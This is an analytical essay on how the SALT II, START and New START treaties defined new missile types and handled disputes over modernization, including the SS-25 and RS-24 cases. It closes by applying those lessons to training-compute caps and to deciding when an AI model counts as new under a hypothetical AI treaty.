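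The United States kept most of its missile warheads at sea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) puts the number on U.S. submarines at 5,000. That would be an average of more than seven for each of the 656 submarine launchers the country had declared in 1979.

The missiles also grew. In 1972 the parties had agreed to enlarge silos by no more than 10 to 15%, but had not agreed on how large a missile could be. The American delegation declared unilaterally that it would regard any missile much bigger than the largest existing light ICBM as a heavy one, which the treaty restricted. Soviet negotiators made clear they did not accept this. By early 1975 the Soviet Union was replacing the SS-11, which had a volume of about 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100. The State Department concluded that this did not violate the agreement.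 Even the Heritage study, which is very critical of Soviet conduct, treats it as a breach only of the American declaration.

The limit on silos was also ambiguous. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume rises with the square of its diameter. Widening it by 15% adds 32% to the volume, and also deepening it by 15% brings the increase to 52%. Engineers could gain more room by expelling the missile with compressed gas before its engine fired, because the silo then needed less empty space around the missile.

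A bigger missile generally has more throw-weight, which the treaty defines as the combined weight of the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and penetration aids such as decoys. With more throw-weight, a country can put more or heavier warheads on a missile. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that by the late 1970s Americans often assumed the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of the US ICBM force with as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles would carry enough to aim two at nearly every American silo. American submarines and bombers would still have been able to devastate the Soviet economy, but the fear shows that the frozen number of launchers revealed little about the balance between the two forces.

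### How the parties defined a new type

A joint draft from November 1975, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, contained a promise to exercise restraint in developing new types of weapon, but its article on ICBMs did not prohibit them. According to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the Carter administration later proposed a ban on all new ICBM types to slow the race in quality, but the Soviet Union refused, and the two sides eventually settled on one new missile type each. The United States could go ahead with the MX, which it was already planning, and the Soviet Union could choose between a missile with one warhead and a missile with several.

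The resulting rule, paragraph 9 of Article IV, barred both sides from flight-testing or deploying any type of ICBM not flight-tested by 1 May 1979, but allowed each side one new type of light ICBM. A light ICBM could not exceed the SS-19 in launch-weight (the weight of the fully loaded missile) or throw-weight. Each side could deploy many missiles of its new type as long as it stayed within the treaty's limits on launchers.

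An ICBM counted as new if it differed from the missiles tested by that date in any one of these ways:

- it had a different number of stages;
- any stage used solid propellant instead of liquid, or liquid instead of solid;
- its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%.

The parties measured changes against missiles that already existed in May 1979, so a country could not exceed the 5% margin through a series of small changes. Three successive increases of 5% would have added almost 16%, but only the first would have been lawful. A missile's weight could fall by more than 5%, however, if the reduction came from carrying fewer warheads or decoys, with less fuel to match.

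The permitted new type needed a different rule because it had no earlier version to serve as a baseline, and engineers normally alter a design during testing. The number of stages and the type of propellant in each had to stay the same from the first launch. Size and weight could change until the 25th launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. After that, length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight had to stay within 5% of their values at that point. During the last twelve launches of this test period, each of these measurements could vary by no more than 10% between launches, so a country could not test very different missiles and choose between them at the end. Each side also had to tell the other promptly when it made the first launch and when the design became fixed.

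Suppose a new missile weighed between 78 and 84 tonnes on launches 14 to 25, and 82 tonnes on the 25th. The tests would comply, because the heaviest missile was less than 8% heavier than the lightest. Every later missile of that type would have to weigh between 77.9 and 86.1 tonnes. If the designers found after the 25th launch that they needed a 90-tonne missile, the treaty would not allow it.

### Limits on warheads and silos

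A ban on new types would have achieved little if the parties could load more warheads onto existing missiles. They therefore agreed not to test or deploy any existing ICBM with more warheads than it had carried in tests by 1 May 1979. The Minuteman III had carried seven, but the United States promised to keep to three. The new type could carry up to ten, the most any ICBM had carried by that date. Once its test period ended, it was also limited to the most it had carried in that period.

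The parties also tried to prevent less obvious ways of adding warheads. A missile releases each warhead after a manoeuvre that points it at the target. A country might rehearse 15 such manoeuvres while releasing only ten warheads, so the treaty counted the manoeuvres whether or not a warhead followed. It also set minimum warhead weights. An existing ICBM with several warheads could not carry any warhead lighter than the lightest that type had carried in earlier tests.

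Under a separate rule, if an existing missile had a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight. For example, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms needed a warhead of at least 500 kilograms. If the warhead weighed only 300 kilograms, the missile might have enough spare capacity to carry another one, and its owner could convert it quickly in a crisis. This rule later became important in the dispute over the SS-25.

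SALT II replaced the vague 1972 limit on enlarging silos with a maximum increase of 32% in volume, equivalent to widening a silo by 15% without deepening it. In the 1975 draft, the Americans wanted any increases in length and diameter to add up to no more than 15%, while the Soviet wording simply allowed the dimensions to grow by 10 to 15%. The volume limit removed the ambiguity that might have allowed a 52% increase in volume, although a country could now deepen a silo by 32% if it did not widen it.

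The negotiators sometimes took the more direct approach of banning a specific missile. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16 missile, and not to make its third stage or warhead section. This avoided any argument about margins, but it was possible only because both sides knew the missile and could name it.

Article X allowed the parties to modernize and replace their weapons except where another provision of the treaty prohibited it. A government objecting to a missile therefore had to identify the limit the missile exceeded, not just show that it was better than its predecessor.

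### What the limits left out

The most important omission was accuracy. Military analysts commonly approximate a warhead's ability to destroy a silo as

K = Y^(2/3) / d²

where Y is the explosive power and d is the typical distance by which the warhead misses. Halving the miss distance improves K as much as making the explosion eight times as powerful. An engineer could fit a better guidance system to a Minuteman III or an SS-18 without changing its size or weight, and it would remain an existing type.

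The negotiators limited size and weight because they thought they could check them, although these limits did not cover everything that made a missile more dangerous. Neither side had inspectors at the other's test ranges, so each relied on satellites and on watching test flights from a distance. From this they could estimate a missile's length or the weight of its payload. To judge its accuracy, they would also have needed to know exactly where its operators had aimed it.

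The table applies the ICBM rules to some possible changes to an existing missile.

| Change | Result under SALT II |
|---|---|
| Add a stage | New type |
| Replace liquid propellant with solid | New type |
| Make the missile 6% longer | New type |
| Add 4% to its throw-weight | Permitted |
| Halve its miss distance by improving guidance | Permitted |
| Add a warhead beyond the tested maximum | Prohibited |

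SALT II did not ban new types of submarine missile. The treaty text published by the American Presidency Project limits each missile to 14 warheads and to the weight of the SS-19, but each side could test and deploy as many new types as it liked within those limits. Each also had to notify the other when it first installed an additional type with MIRVs on a submarine, so the negotiators clearly expected new ones. The 1975 draft had contained an article headed "New type submarine launchers sublimit", which the final treaty dropped. According to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Moscow, the Soviet Union deployed two new submarine missiles in the 1980s, the SS-N-20 and SS-N-23. Neither counted against the Soviet allowance of one new ICBM.

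The treaty also left research and design unrestricted, because the ban applied only from the first flight test. A laboratory could design several new ICBMs and build their components. Starting the ban at flight testing made it easier to verify, since the other side could observe a test but not design work. However, a country could lawfully be close to testing a second new type when the treaty expired.

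Even the one permitted missile could add considerably to a country's warheads. If the United States had replaced all 550 of its three-warhead Minuteman IIIs with ten-warhead MXs, the warheads on those launchers would have increased from 1,650 to 5,500, while the number of launchers with MIRVs stayed the same. Ralph Earle, who had led the American delegation in the final stage of the talks, told the Washington Post in 1986 that the restriction on new types was only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that the United States had wanted.

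### Was the SS-25 a second new type?

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with several warheads, and declared it to be its one permitted new type. In early 1983 it began testing another ICBM, a single-warhead missile that American officials called the SS-25. The Soviet government claimed that the SS-25 was a modernization of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. If so, it did not count towards the allowance.

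The dispute centred on throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the SS-25 had 50% more than the SS-13, ten times the permitted difference of 5%. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's. For him to be right, the combined errors had to be large. If the SS-13's true throw-weight was 20% above the American estimate, for example, the SS-25's had to be at least 16% below its estimate to meet the limit.

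Neither government could settle the matter from the data they had exchanged, which covered numbers of launchers but not the dimensions and weights of missiles. The Soviet Union would not disclose the SS-25's specifications, so American analysts calculated them from observations of test flights and from telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground on some 40 to 60 channels. The Soviet Union had encoded part of this telemetry since the mid-1970s. SALT II permitted encoding unless it impeded verification, and American officials conceded that it took judgement to decide when it did. They said the encoding was heaviest on the SS-25.

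The United States also argued that the SS-25 broke the treaty even if it was an existing type, as the Soviet Union claimed. In that case, its warhead had to make up at least half of its throw-weight. In a report to Congress that the Reagan Library (1984) reproduces, President Reagan's administration said that the warhead was lighter than this in the only test for which it had data. By that reasoning, the Soviet Union had tested either a forbidden second new type or an existing type with a warhead that was too light.

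American officials became more certain of the new-type charge over time. In January 1984 they called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and the violation probable. In February 1985 Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had violated the rule (Reagan Library, 1985). Later that year his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, confirmed that the missile was in service and called it an "unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*.

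Moscow did not change its position. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact* reported that Vladimir Lomeiko of the Soviet Foreign Ministry denied that any deployment had breached the treaty. *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, also in the Los Angeles Times, quoted the state news agency Tass as saying that no second new missile type existed.

The American case on throw-weight seems stronger, because the estimated difference was so far above 5%. The Moscow arms control centre also lists the SS-24 and SS-25 as two new ICBM types of the 1980s, although it may be using the phrase in its everyday sense rather than the treaty's. But the Soviet Union had chosen its defence well, because the definition compared a new missile with any that had flown by May 1979, which gave a country with many old designs many possible baselines. The SS-13 baseline was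 also relatively hard for outsiders to check, because they had to estimate the throw-weight of both a missile designed two decades earlier and its supposed successor.

The Federation of American Scientists thought in 1984 that the Soviet Union was plainly exploiting loopholes, as it had done before, but that the Americans could prove few if any of their charges. It also questioned how much was at stake, because the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985 and the Soviet Union would gain at most a few years' head start on a second missile. Many American defence specialists even welcomed a mobile missile of this kind.

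The Soviet Union carried the single-warhead SS-25 on trucks, which made it hard to find and destroy. A country whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to fire them early in a crisis, and a missile with one warhead is less useful than one with ten for destroying many silos at once. Yet the SS-25 was the missile in dispute, while the treaty's exception for one new type allowed the SS-24, which carried several warheads. The rule restricted new types of missile whether or not they made war more likely.

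### The MX and Midgetman

The United States used its exception for the MX, also known as the Peacekeeper. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, the missile first flew in 1983. It had four stages and could carry up to ten warheads, the treaty's maximum. The Carter administration had first proposed a ban with no exceptions, which would have ruled out the MX, but the Soviet Union refused, and the resulting compromise allowed it.

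The Americans were also working on a second new ICBM, the single-warhead Midgetman. In January 1984, four days after Washington published its charges, the Soviet Union accused the United States of intending to break the one-new-type rule itself. American officials told the Washington Post in 1986 that Midgetman was not a violation because it was still far from its first flight test. They read the treaty correctly, since it did not restrict development. But both countries wanted a missile with several warheads and a missile with one, and the treaty allowed each of them only one new design.

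The Soviet and American choices differed mainly in timing and in the existing missiles each country could point to. The Soviet Union tested both of its new missiles while the treaty was supposed to apply and presented one as an old design. The United States tested one and kept the other, Midgetman, in development. If SALT II had lasted longer, the United States would have had to postpone Midgetman, claim that it modernized an older missile, or ask the Soviet Union to change the rule.

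### How long the rule applied

President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. It met considerable opposition there. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering the treaty. The Senate never approved it, and it never entered into force.

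The signatures still had some legal force at first, because countries that have signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before they decide whether to ratify it. That duty ended in 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify, and the two governments' commitment to the treaty became purely political. Reagan said in 1982 that he would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and Moscow responded in similar terms. All the tests of the SS-24, SS-25 and MX took place after the legal duty ended, so the rule on new types was never legally binding when either country tested a missile to which it applied.

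The treaty's weak status may have made verification worse. Earle believed, though he called this view subjective, that the Soviet Union encoded more of its telemetry after learning that the United States would not ratify. The parties could raise complaints in the joint Standing Consultative Commission, but NTI notes that the treaty had no mechanism for dealing with a violation. American officials raised the SS-25 there and received no answer that satisfied them.

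The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reports that the United States decided to keep observing SALT II after it expired on 31 December 1985, despite accusing the Soviet Union of violations in nine cases under various agreements. Both sides had something to lose if the limits ended, but the Federation of American Scientists argued that the limits helped the United States in particular, because Soviet factories could produce new missiles faster than American factories could.

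Reagan ended the arrangement in May 1986. He cited Soviet violations, notably the SS-25 and the encoding of telemetry, and said the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. According to Weinberger, the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s by then.

The numerical limits continued to influence both countries for several years. At the end of 1989, the United States was only 61 above the ceiling of 1,320 on missile launchers with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The Soviet Union was below that ceiling but above the overall limit of 2,250 launchers and bombers. In 1991, START replaced SALT II and defined "new type" differently.

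## START and modernization within numerical limits

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) set different terms from SALT II. Each side could build and deploy new types of missile, but it had to count every new missile towards its total forces and cut that total over seven years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in July 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*, it entered into force in December 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had taken over its role, and expired on 5 December 2009.

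### Ceilings that fell in stages

The text in the State Department's *START Treaty* sets three deadlines, counted from the day the treaty took effect.

| Limit for each side | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Warheads attributed to them | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Warheads attributed to ballistic missiles | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |
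| Warheads attributed to mobile ICBMs | No limit | No limit | 1,100 |
| Heavy ICBMs | No limit | No limit | 154 |
| Warheads attributed to heavy ICBMs | No limit | No limit | 1,540 |
| Total throw-weight of ballistic missiles | No limit | No limit | 3,600 tonnes |

The warhead figures are based on a number the parties agreed on for each type of missile. Every deployed missile of that type counted for that number, regardless of how many warheads it carried. The Trident D-5, an American submarine missile, counted for eight warheads, but Pifer (2010) notes in *New START* that most if not all of these missiles carried fewer by 2010. The rule made verification easier because each side could calculate the other's total by counting missiles and multiplying. Inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than its agreed number.

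START counted fewer warheads for bombers than they could carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted for ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones for eight. A nuclear bomber without such missiles counted for one, however many bombs it carried. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the maximum load of a heavy bomber at 16 to 20 weapons. With 16 cruise missiles each, 150 American bombers would have carried 2,400 and counted for 1,500. A country could therefore have had more than 6,000 actual warheads without breaking the treaty. American negotiators had pushed for the lower count because bombers are slow, can turn back and have to get past air defences, so they are less suited to a surprise attack.

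The throw-weight ceiling limited how much a country could gain from larger missiles. SALT II had restricted the throw-weight of each missile, and START also capped the total. In one of the last START data exchanges, Russia declared about 2,300 tonnes and the United States about 1,700, so by then the ceiling was restraining neither country.

### What Article V prohibited

Article V of START permitted modernization and replacement except where the treaty prohibited them, much as Article X of SALT II had. But START set no general limit on the number of new missile types, on land or at sea. Most of its prohibitions on new designs concerned heavy ICBMs, which in practice meant the Soviet SS-18 with its ten warheads. Neither side could produce, test or deploy a new type of heavy ICBM, increase the launch-weight or throw-weight of an existing one, or put heavy missiles on submarines or mobile launchers.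 Either side could build a new silo for a heavy missile only to replace one it had eliminated.

The Soviet Union had to take SS-18 missiles out of service to meet the limit of 1,540 warheads, because the treaty forbade it to declare fewer than ten warheads on each missile. It could still give the remaining 154 missiles better guidance.

START's ban on new heavy missiles applied as soon as a country built a single prototype, whereas SALT II's ban on new types applied only from the first flight test. The American analysis of the treaty's terms, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, explains that the negotiators chose the word "produce" over SALT II's "develop" partly because it was easier to verify that a country was not producing something.

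START limited every ballistic missile to a maximum of ten warheads. It also prohibited testing or deploying a missile with more warheads than the number counted for its type, and neither side could later raise that number. A country that wanted several warheads on a missile counted as carrying one therefore needed a new type.

### What made a missile new

START's definition resembled SALT II's, but most of its margins were wider.

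| Difference from an earlier missile | New type under SALT II | New type under START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any difference | Any difference |
| Solid or liquid propellant in any stage | Any difference | Any difference |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | At least 10% |
| Length | More than 5% | At least 10%, without the front section |
| Length of the first stage | Not a criterion | At least 10% |
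| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | At least 5%, first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of at least 21%, if the first stage is also at least 5% longer or shorter |

Under either treaty, one difference was enough to make a missile a new type, but START required that difference to be larger because classifying a missile as new had a different consequence. SALT II prohibited most new types, so a government had reason to present a new missile as an old one, as the Soviet Union did with the SS-25. Under START, a government that wanted more warheads on a missile had reason to present an old design as new. According to FAS, the negotiators wanted to require significant engineering and flight-testing effort before a country could claim a new type.

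Under START, a new missile also had to be compared with every type declared before it, including those declared after the treaty was signed. It could differ from one type in its number of stages and from another in its diameter. If its owner relied on throw-weight, however, the 21% increase and the 5% change in the first stage had to be relative to the same earlier type. Moving a missile from a silo to a submarine did not make it a new type.

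Under START, the parties could check these figures better than they could for the SS-25. The treaty banned encrypting telemetry, with limited exceptions. If a country claimed that a missile was a new type because of its launch-weight, the other side could weigh both missiles or agree on another way to determine their weight. The treaty also listed the SS-13 and SS-25 as separate existing types, so the old argument about them no longer affected the count. It classified the American Midgetman, still in development, as a prototype.

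A prototype missile did not count towards START's central limits. A new type remained a prototype as long as it had made no more than 20 test flights, none of its launchers had been deployed, and its owner had not yet assigned it warheads or throw-weight. This allowed engineers to change or cancel a design before it counted against their country's limits.

### How many warheads a new missile counted for

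Once a new type of missile began to count under START, each missile of that type counted as carrying the largest number of warheads the type had carried in a test. As in SALT II, a manoeuvre that rehearsed the release of a warhead counted as a release. Under this rule alone, a government could have tested a large missile with only a few warheads and kept room for more. START therefore set a minimum count for new types with a single warhead and for those with several warheads on a front section of an existing design. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead the type had carried in a test, rounded down.

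Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms, a front section of an existing design, and warheads that weigh 150 kilograms each, and has flown with up to four of them. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 800 kilograms, which divided by 150 is 5.3, so the minimum is five. The missile counts for five warheads even though it has never carried more than four. A hundred such missiles would use up 500 of the 6,000 warheads allowed. If the warheads weighed 250 kilograms each, the minimum would be three, so the missile would count for the four it had carried.

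SALT II had prohibited spare capacity on existing single-warhead missiles, whereas START allowed it on new types but could count it as extra warheads. A new missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and one 150-kilogram warhead would have been lawful but would have counted as two warheads.

The negotiators could not agree in advance on how to apply the 40% rule to front sections of a fundamentally new design, so they left this to a joint commission that handled questions about the treaty. Until the commission agreed on a rule, such a missile would count as having the number of warheads it had carried in tests. Each side could have only two new missile types of this kind while the treaty lasted.

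The treaty also addressed the possibility that a country would reduce the number of warheads on old missiles and then use the room for new missiles with more. Each side could lower the numbers for certain existing types, by up to 1,250 warheads in total. But if it lowered the number for an ICBM from six to four, for example, none of its new ICBM types could count for more than four. (Reductions on the American Minuteman III did not have this effect.)

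Under these rules, modernization could use up part of a country's allowance. If a country replaced 100 single-warhead missiles with 100 new ones that counted for six warheads each, it added 500 warheads to its total, and if it was already at a ceiling, it had to remove 500 elsewhere. If the new missiles also carried one warhead each, the total stayed the same, however much better the missiles were.

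### Topol-M and the RS-24

Russia calls the SS-25 the Topol. Its successor, the Topol-M, entered service in 1997, and Russia declared it a variant of the Topol. The table uses data Russia declared under START, except for the throw-weight figures, which are approximate.

| Measurement | Topol | Topol-M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3% |
| Diameter of first stage | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3% |
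| Launch-weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +5% |
| Length of first stage, as measured for the new-type test | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −7% |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% |

Both missiles have three stages. Under SALT II, the increase in throw-weight alone would have made the Topol-M a new type. Under START it did not count as one, because the increase was just under the 21% threshold and none of the other changes was large enough. It was so close that the negotiators may have chosen the threshold with this missile in mind.

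Russia could therefore deploy the Topol-M without declaring a new type, but only with one warhead. FAS reports that Russia put 60 of them into silos that had held the SS-19, at an average of fewer than four a year, and 18 on mobile launchers. An SS-19 carried up to six warheads. If all 60 of the replaced SS-19s had carried six, replacing them removed a net 300 warheads. Because the counting rule tied each Topol-M to one warhead, modernizing the force also made it smaller.

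In May 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, later named Yars, with multiple warheads. FAS describes the missile as essentially a Topol-M with a modified "bus", the part that releases the warheads. The test broke START if the RS-24 belonged to the Topol type, which counted as carrying only one warhead, but was lawful if the RS-24 was a new type.

The answer depended on which missile served as the baseline. Compared with the Topol, a missile with the Topol-M's first stage already met the requirement for a 5% change in length. It would then have counted as a new type with a throw-weight of 1,210 kilograms, only about ten kilograms more than the Topol-M's. Compared with the Topol-M, the first stage had not changed, so no increase in throw-weight would have been enough. The wording favours Russia, since the treaty compared new missiles with declared types and the Topol-M had never been a declared type.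 But adding ten kilograms would not have taken the significant engineering effort that the definition was supposed to require.

The prototype rule helped Russia too, because Russia could test the RS-24 up to 20 times before assigning it a throw-weight or a number of warheads. In October 2009 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Andrei Shvaichenko, said deployment would begin that December, according to Interfax's *Russia to start deploying ICBMs with multiple warheads in December*. START expired on December 5, and *Russian nuclear weapons 2023* (2023) gives 2010 as the year the missile entered service. The treaty may have delayed deployment, though the missile would have needed some years of testing anyway.

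The Washington Times (2010) reported that Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican, accused Russia in 2009 of cheating "if not in the letter of the START agreement, at least in its spirit". Russia denied any violation. The article also describes the State Department's 2005 compliance report, which predates the RS-24 missile's first flight. In that report, the department complained that the United States could not determine whether Russia had exceeded the treaty's warhead limits, and that Russia had not accounted for some mobile missiles, had refused to let inspectors measure missile canisters and had failed to provide test data.

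Newspapers and advocates drew opposite conclusions from the next public report, released in July 2010. The Washington Times (2010) wrote that Russia had continued to violate START until it expired, and quoted the report's statement that long-standing issues existed "notwithstanding the overall success of START implementation". The Arms Control Association's *State Dept. Report Supports New START; Post's Initial Story Misleading* (2010) quoted the report's finding that Russia had complied "for the 15-year term of the Treaty". RIA Novosti's *No evidence of Russian cheating on START I* (2010) reported that Rose Gottemoeller, the assistant secretary of state responsible for compliance, also rejected the charge of cheating.

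The two findings are compatible if Russia kept to the main limits but obstructed some of the checks. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* notes that earlier reports had tracked all the issues for years. Since the last public report dated from 2005, the RS-24, first tested in 2007, was apparently not among them. Kyl's charge therefore seems never to have become an official American finding.

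### New START counts the actual warheads

The two countries signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The parties had until February 2018 to comply.

Under New START, each missile counted for the warheads it actually carried, though a bomber still counted for one. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. Pifer explains that START had needed a definition of a new type to stop a country from loading several warheads onto an existing single-warhead missile. Counting the actual warheads made that definition unnecessary. An RS-24 with four warheads counted for four, whether or not it was a new type.

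The parties also dropped the separate limits on heavy and mobile missiles and on throw-weight, so each could choose its own mix of forces. Pifer gives several reasons. With the Cold War over, neither government felt the need to shape the other's forces. Russia had built mobile missiles more slowly than the Americans had feared, and its SS-18s were ageing and came from a factory in now-independent Ukraine. He expected Russia to give up heavy ICBMs, but it developed the Sarmat to succeed the SS-18.

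The two countries disagreed over sharing telemetry, the data from missile tests, because they were modernizing at different speeds. Russia was developing new missiles, while the United States planned to keep the Minuteman III and Trident D-5 for another 20 to 30 years. Russian negotiators argued that if both sides shared all their data, the Americans would learn a great deal about new Russian designs, while Russia would learn little about missiles it had watched for years. The treaty required each side to share data from at most five tests a year.

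START and New START counted warheads differently, so the 74% drop in the limit, from 6,000 to 1,550, was larger than the cut in deployed warheads. According to Pifer, the United States had more than 5,900 warheads under START's counting rules in July 2009 but had deployed only about 2,200. A reduction from 2,200 to 1,550 is about 30%. Russia had almost 3,900 under the same rules, and most analysts thought it had deployed 2,600 to 2,700.

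Article V of New START again permitted modernization and replacement. If a party believed that a new kind of strategic offensive arm was emerging, the article also let it raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which NTI's *New START Treaty* says was to meet at least twice a year. This gave the party a right to discuss the weapon, but did not oblige the other side to stop work on it or count it toward the treaty's limits.

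The omission became important when Russia began developing strategic weapons outside the treaty's categories. In 2019, American officials told Congress that these would not count towards the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Some experts wanted to extend the treaty and then negotiate about the new weapons, most of which would not enter service until late in the 2020s. Others wanted Russia to agree to count them before any extension. In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years without adding the new weapons.

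### What improved beneath the ceilings

The limit on warheads did constrain Russia. According to NTI, Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,512 in March 2014 to 1,796 in September 2016, before the limit became binding, and then fell to 1,444 by the deadline in February 2018. The United States had 1,350 deployed warheads at the deadline.

Meanwhile, Russia replaced its missiles. *Russian nuclear weapons 2023* reports that by 2023 the country had no Topols in service and 193 launchers for the Yars. At an estimated four warheads each, these would carry 772 warheads, about half of what the treaty allowed for the entire force. With single-warhead missiles, the same launchers would have carried 193. Russia could concentrate its warheads on its newest missiles as long as it had fewer elsewhere.

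Like SALT II, START and New START did not limit missile accuracy. Their ceilings also did not cover warheads in storage. Pifer estimated in 2010 that within months the United States could put enough stored warheads back on its missiles to have more than 3,000 deployed in total. He regarded this as insurance against Russian cheating, but it also means that the country could have nearly doubled its deployed force soon after leaving New START.

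### The end of New START

Inspections stopped while the treaty's limits were still in force. They were suspended during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia announced that it would not allow them to resume under the restrictions then in place. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though his government promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. The State Department (2025) reported that Russia's conduct had made it harder to verify compliance, and FAS's *The Aftermath* cites an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

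In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving Russia and the United States without any legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Hours later, Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension of the old limits (Sasipornkarn 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*).

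The American government wants any new agreement to include China, which is expanding its arsenal. According to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow and Washington are without an arms control treaty, a tacit arrangement or talks on a new treaty for the first time since the 1970s, though some older agreements on reducing the risk of accidental war remain in force. On 28 September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

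Trump said on 19 October that he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, if they met at a summit in China the following month. The next day, Peskov repeated his call for talks. But according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, he also said that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals in future talks with Washington.

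## What a modernization allowance for AI models would have to define

SALT II and START both allowed better missiles, and each had to define a new type. A treaty that allowed better AI models would need a similar definition, but it is harder to say when a model is new. A developer can train a model further, use it to teach a smaller one, blend it with others or give it better software tools. After any of these steps, people could reasonably disagree about whether the result was still the same model.

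### Two illustrative allowances

Two hypothetical provisions illustrate what negotiators would have to settle. A one-model allowance, following SALT II, would keep the training cap at 10²⁴ FLOP but let each party train one model with up to 10²⁵ FLOP during a five-year treaty. A free-improvement allowance, closer to START, would let each party train any number of models, with any methods and data, as long as every model stayed under a fixed or falling cap.

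The MIRI draft contains neither a one-model allowance nor free improvement. Its nearest equivalent to a one-model allowance is an exemption that lets officials authorize supervised runs above the cap for activities they consider safe. Its whitelist of techniques rules out free improvement above 10²² FLOP. Aguirre's proposal comes closer to free improvement because it leaves most research unrestricted below a fixed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

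Under a one-model allowance, a party would gain by waiting to train its model. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP after four years would provide 81 times as much effective compute as the same run at the start. With tenfold annual progress, it would provide 10,000 times as much. If one government used its allowance immediately, its rival could later train a far better model under the same clause. The parties could prevent this by reducing the permitted FLOP for each year the allowance went unused, or by limiting the run to methods that existed when they signed. Each government would also have to choose which of its developers could use the allowance.

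With free improvement, the definition of "new" matters mainly for successors to existing models, since any model trained from scratch must stay under the cap anyway. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and wants to train it further the next year. If the total carries over, only 10²³ FLOP remain. If the next version counts as a new model with a total of zero, the developer can add 9 × 10²³ FLOP every year without exceeding the cap. If the cap instead falls threefold a year, the existing model will be above the next year's limit of 3.3 × 10²³, and the parties would have to decide whether its developer may still correct or update it.

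### What could make a model new

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes legal definitions of both terms, but does not claim to settle how much a model must change to become a new one. Negotiators could look at whether training started from scratch, how many FLOP the developer added, or whether the architecture, data or capabilities changed.

Training from scratch begins with random parameters, which an inspector with access to the run could confirm. But a developer could avoid having a run count as training from scratch by starting from an old model's parameters and training for ten times as long. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, would still treat the result as the old model. They define a model as starting with its large pre-training run and including everything the same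 developer does to it afterwards. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It suits the AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to keep assessing them for as long as they are developed and used. But a one-model allowance that used this definition would let each party train its one model indefinitely.

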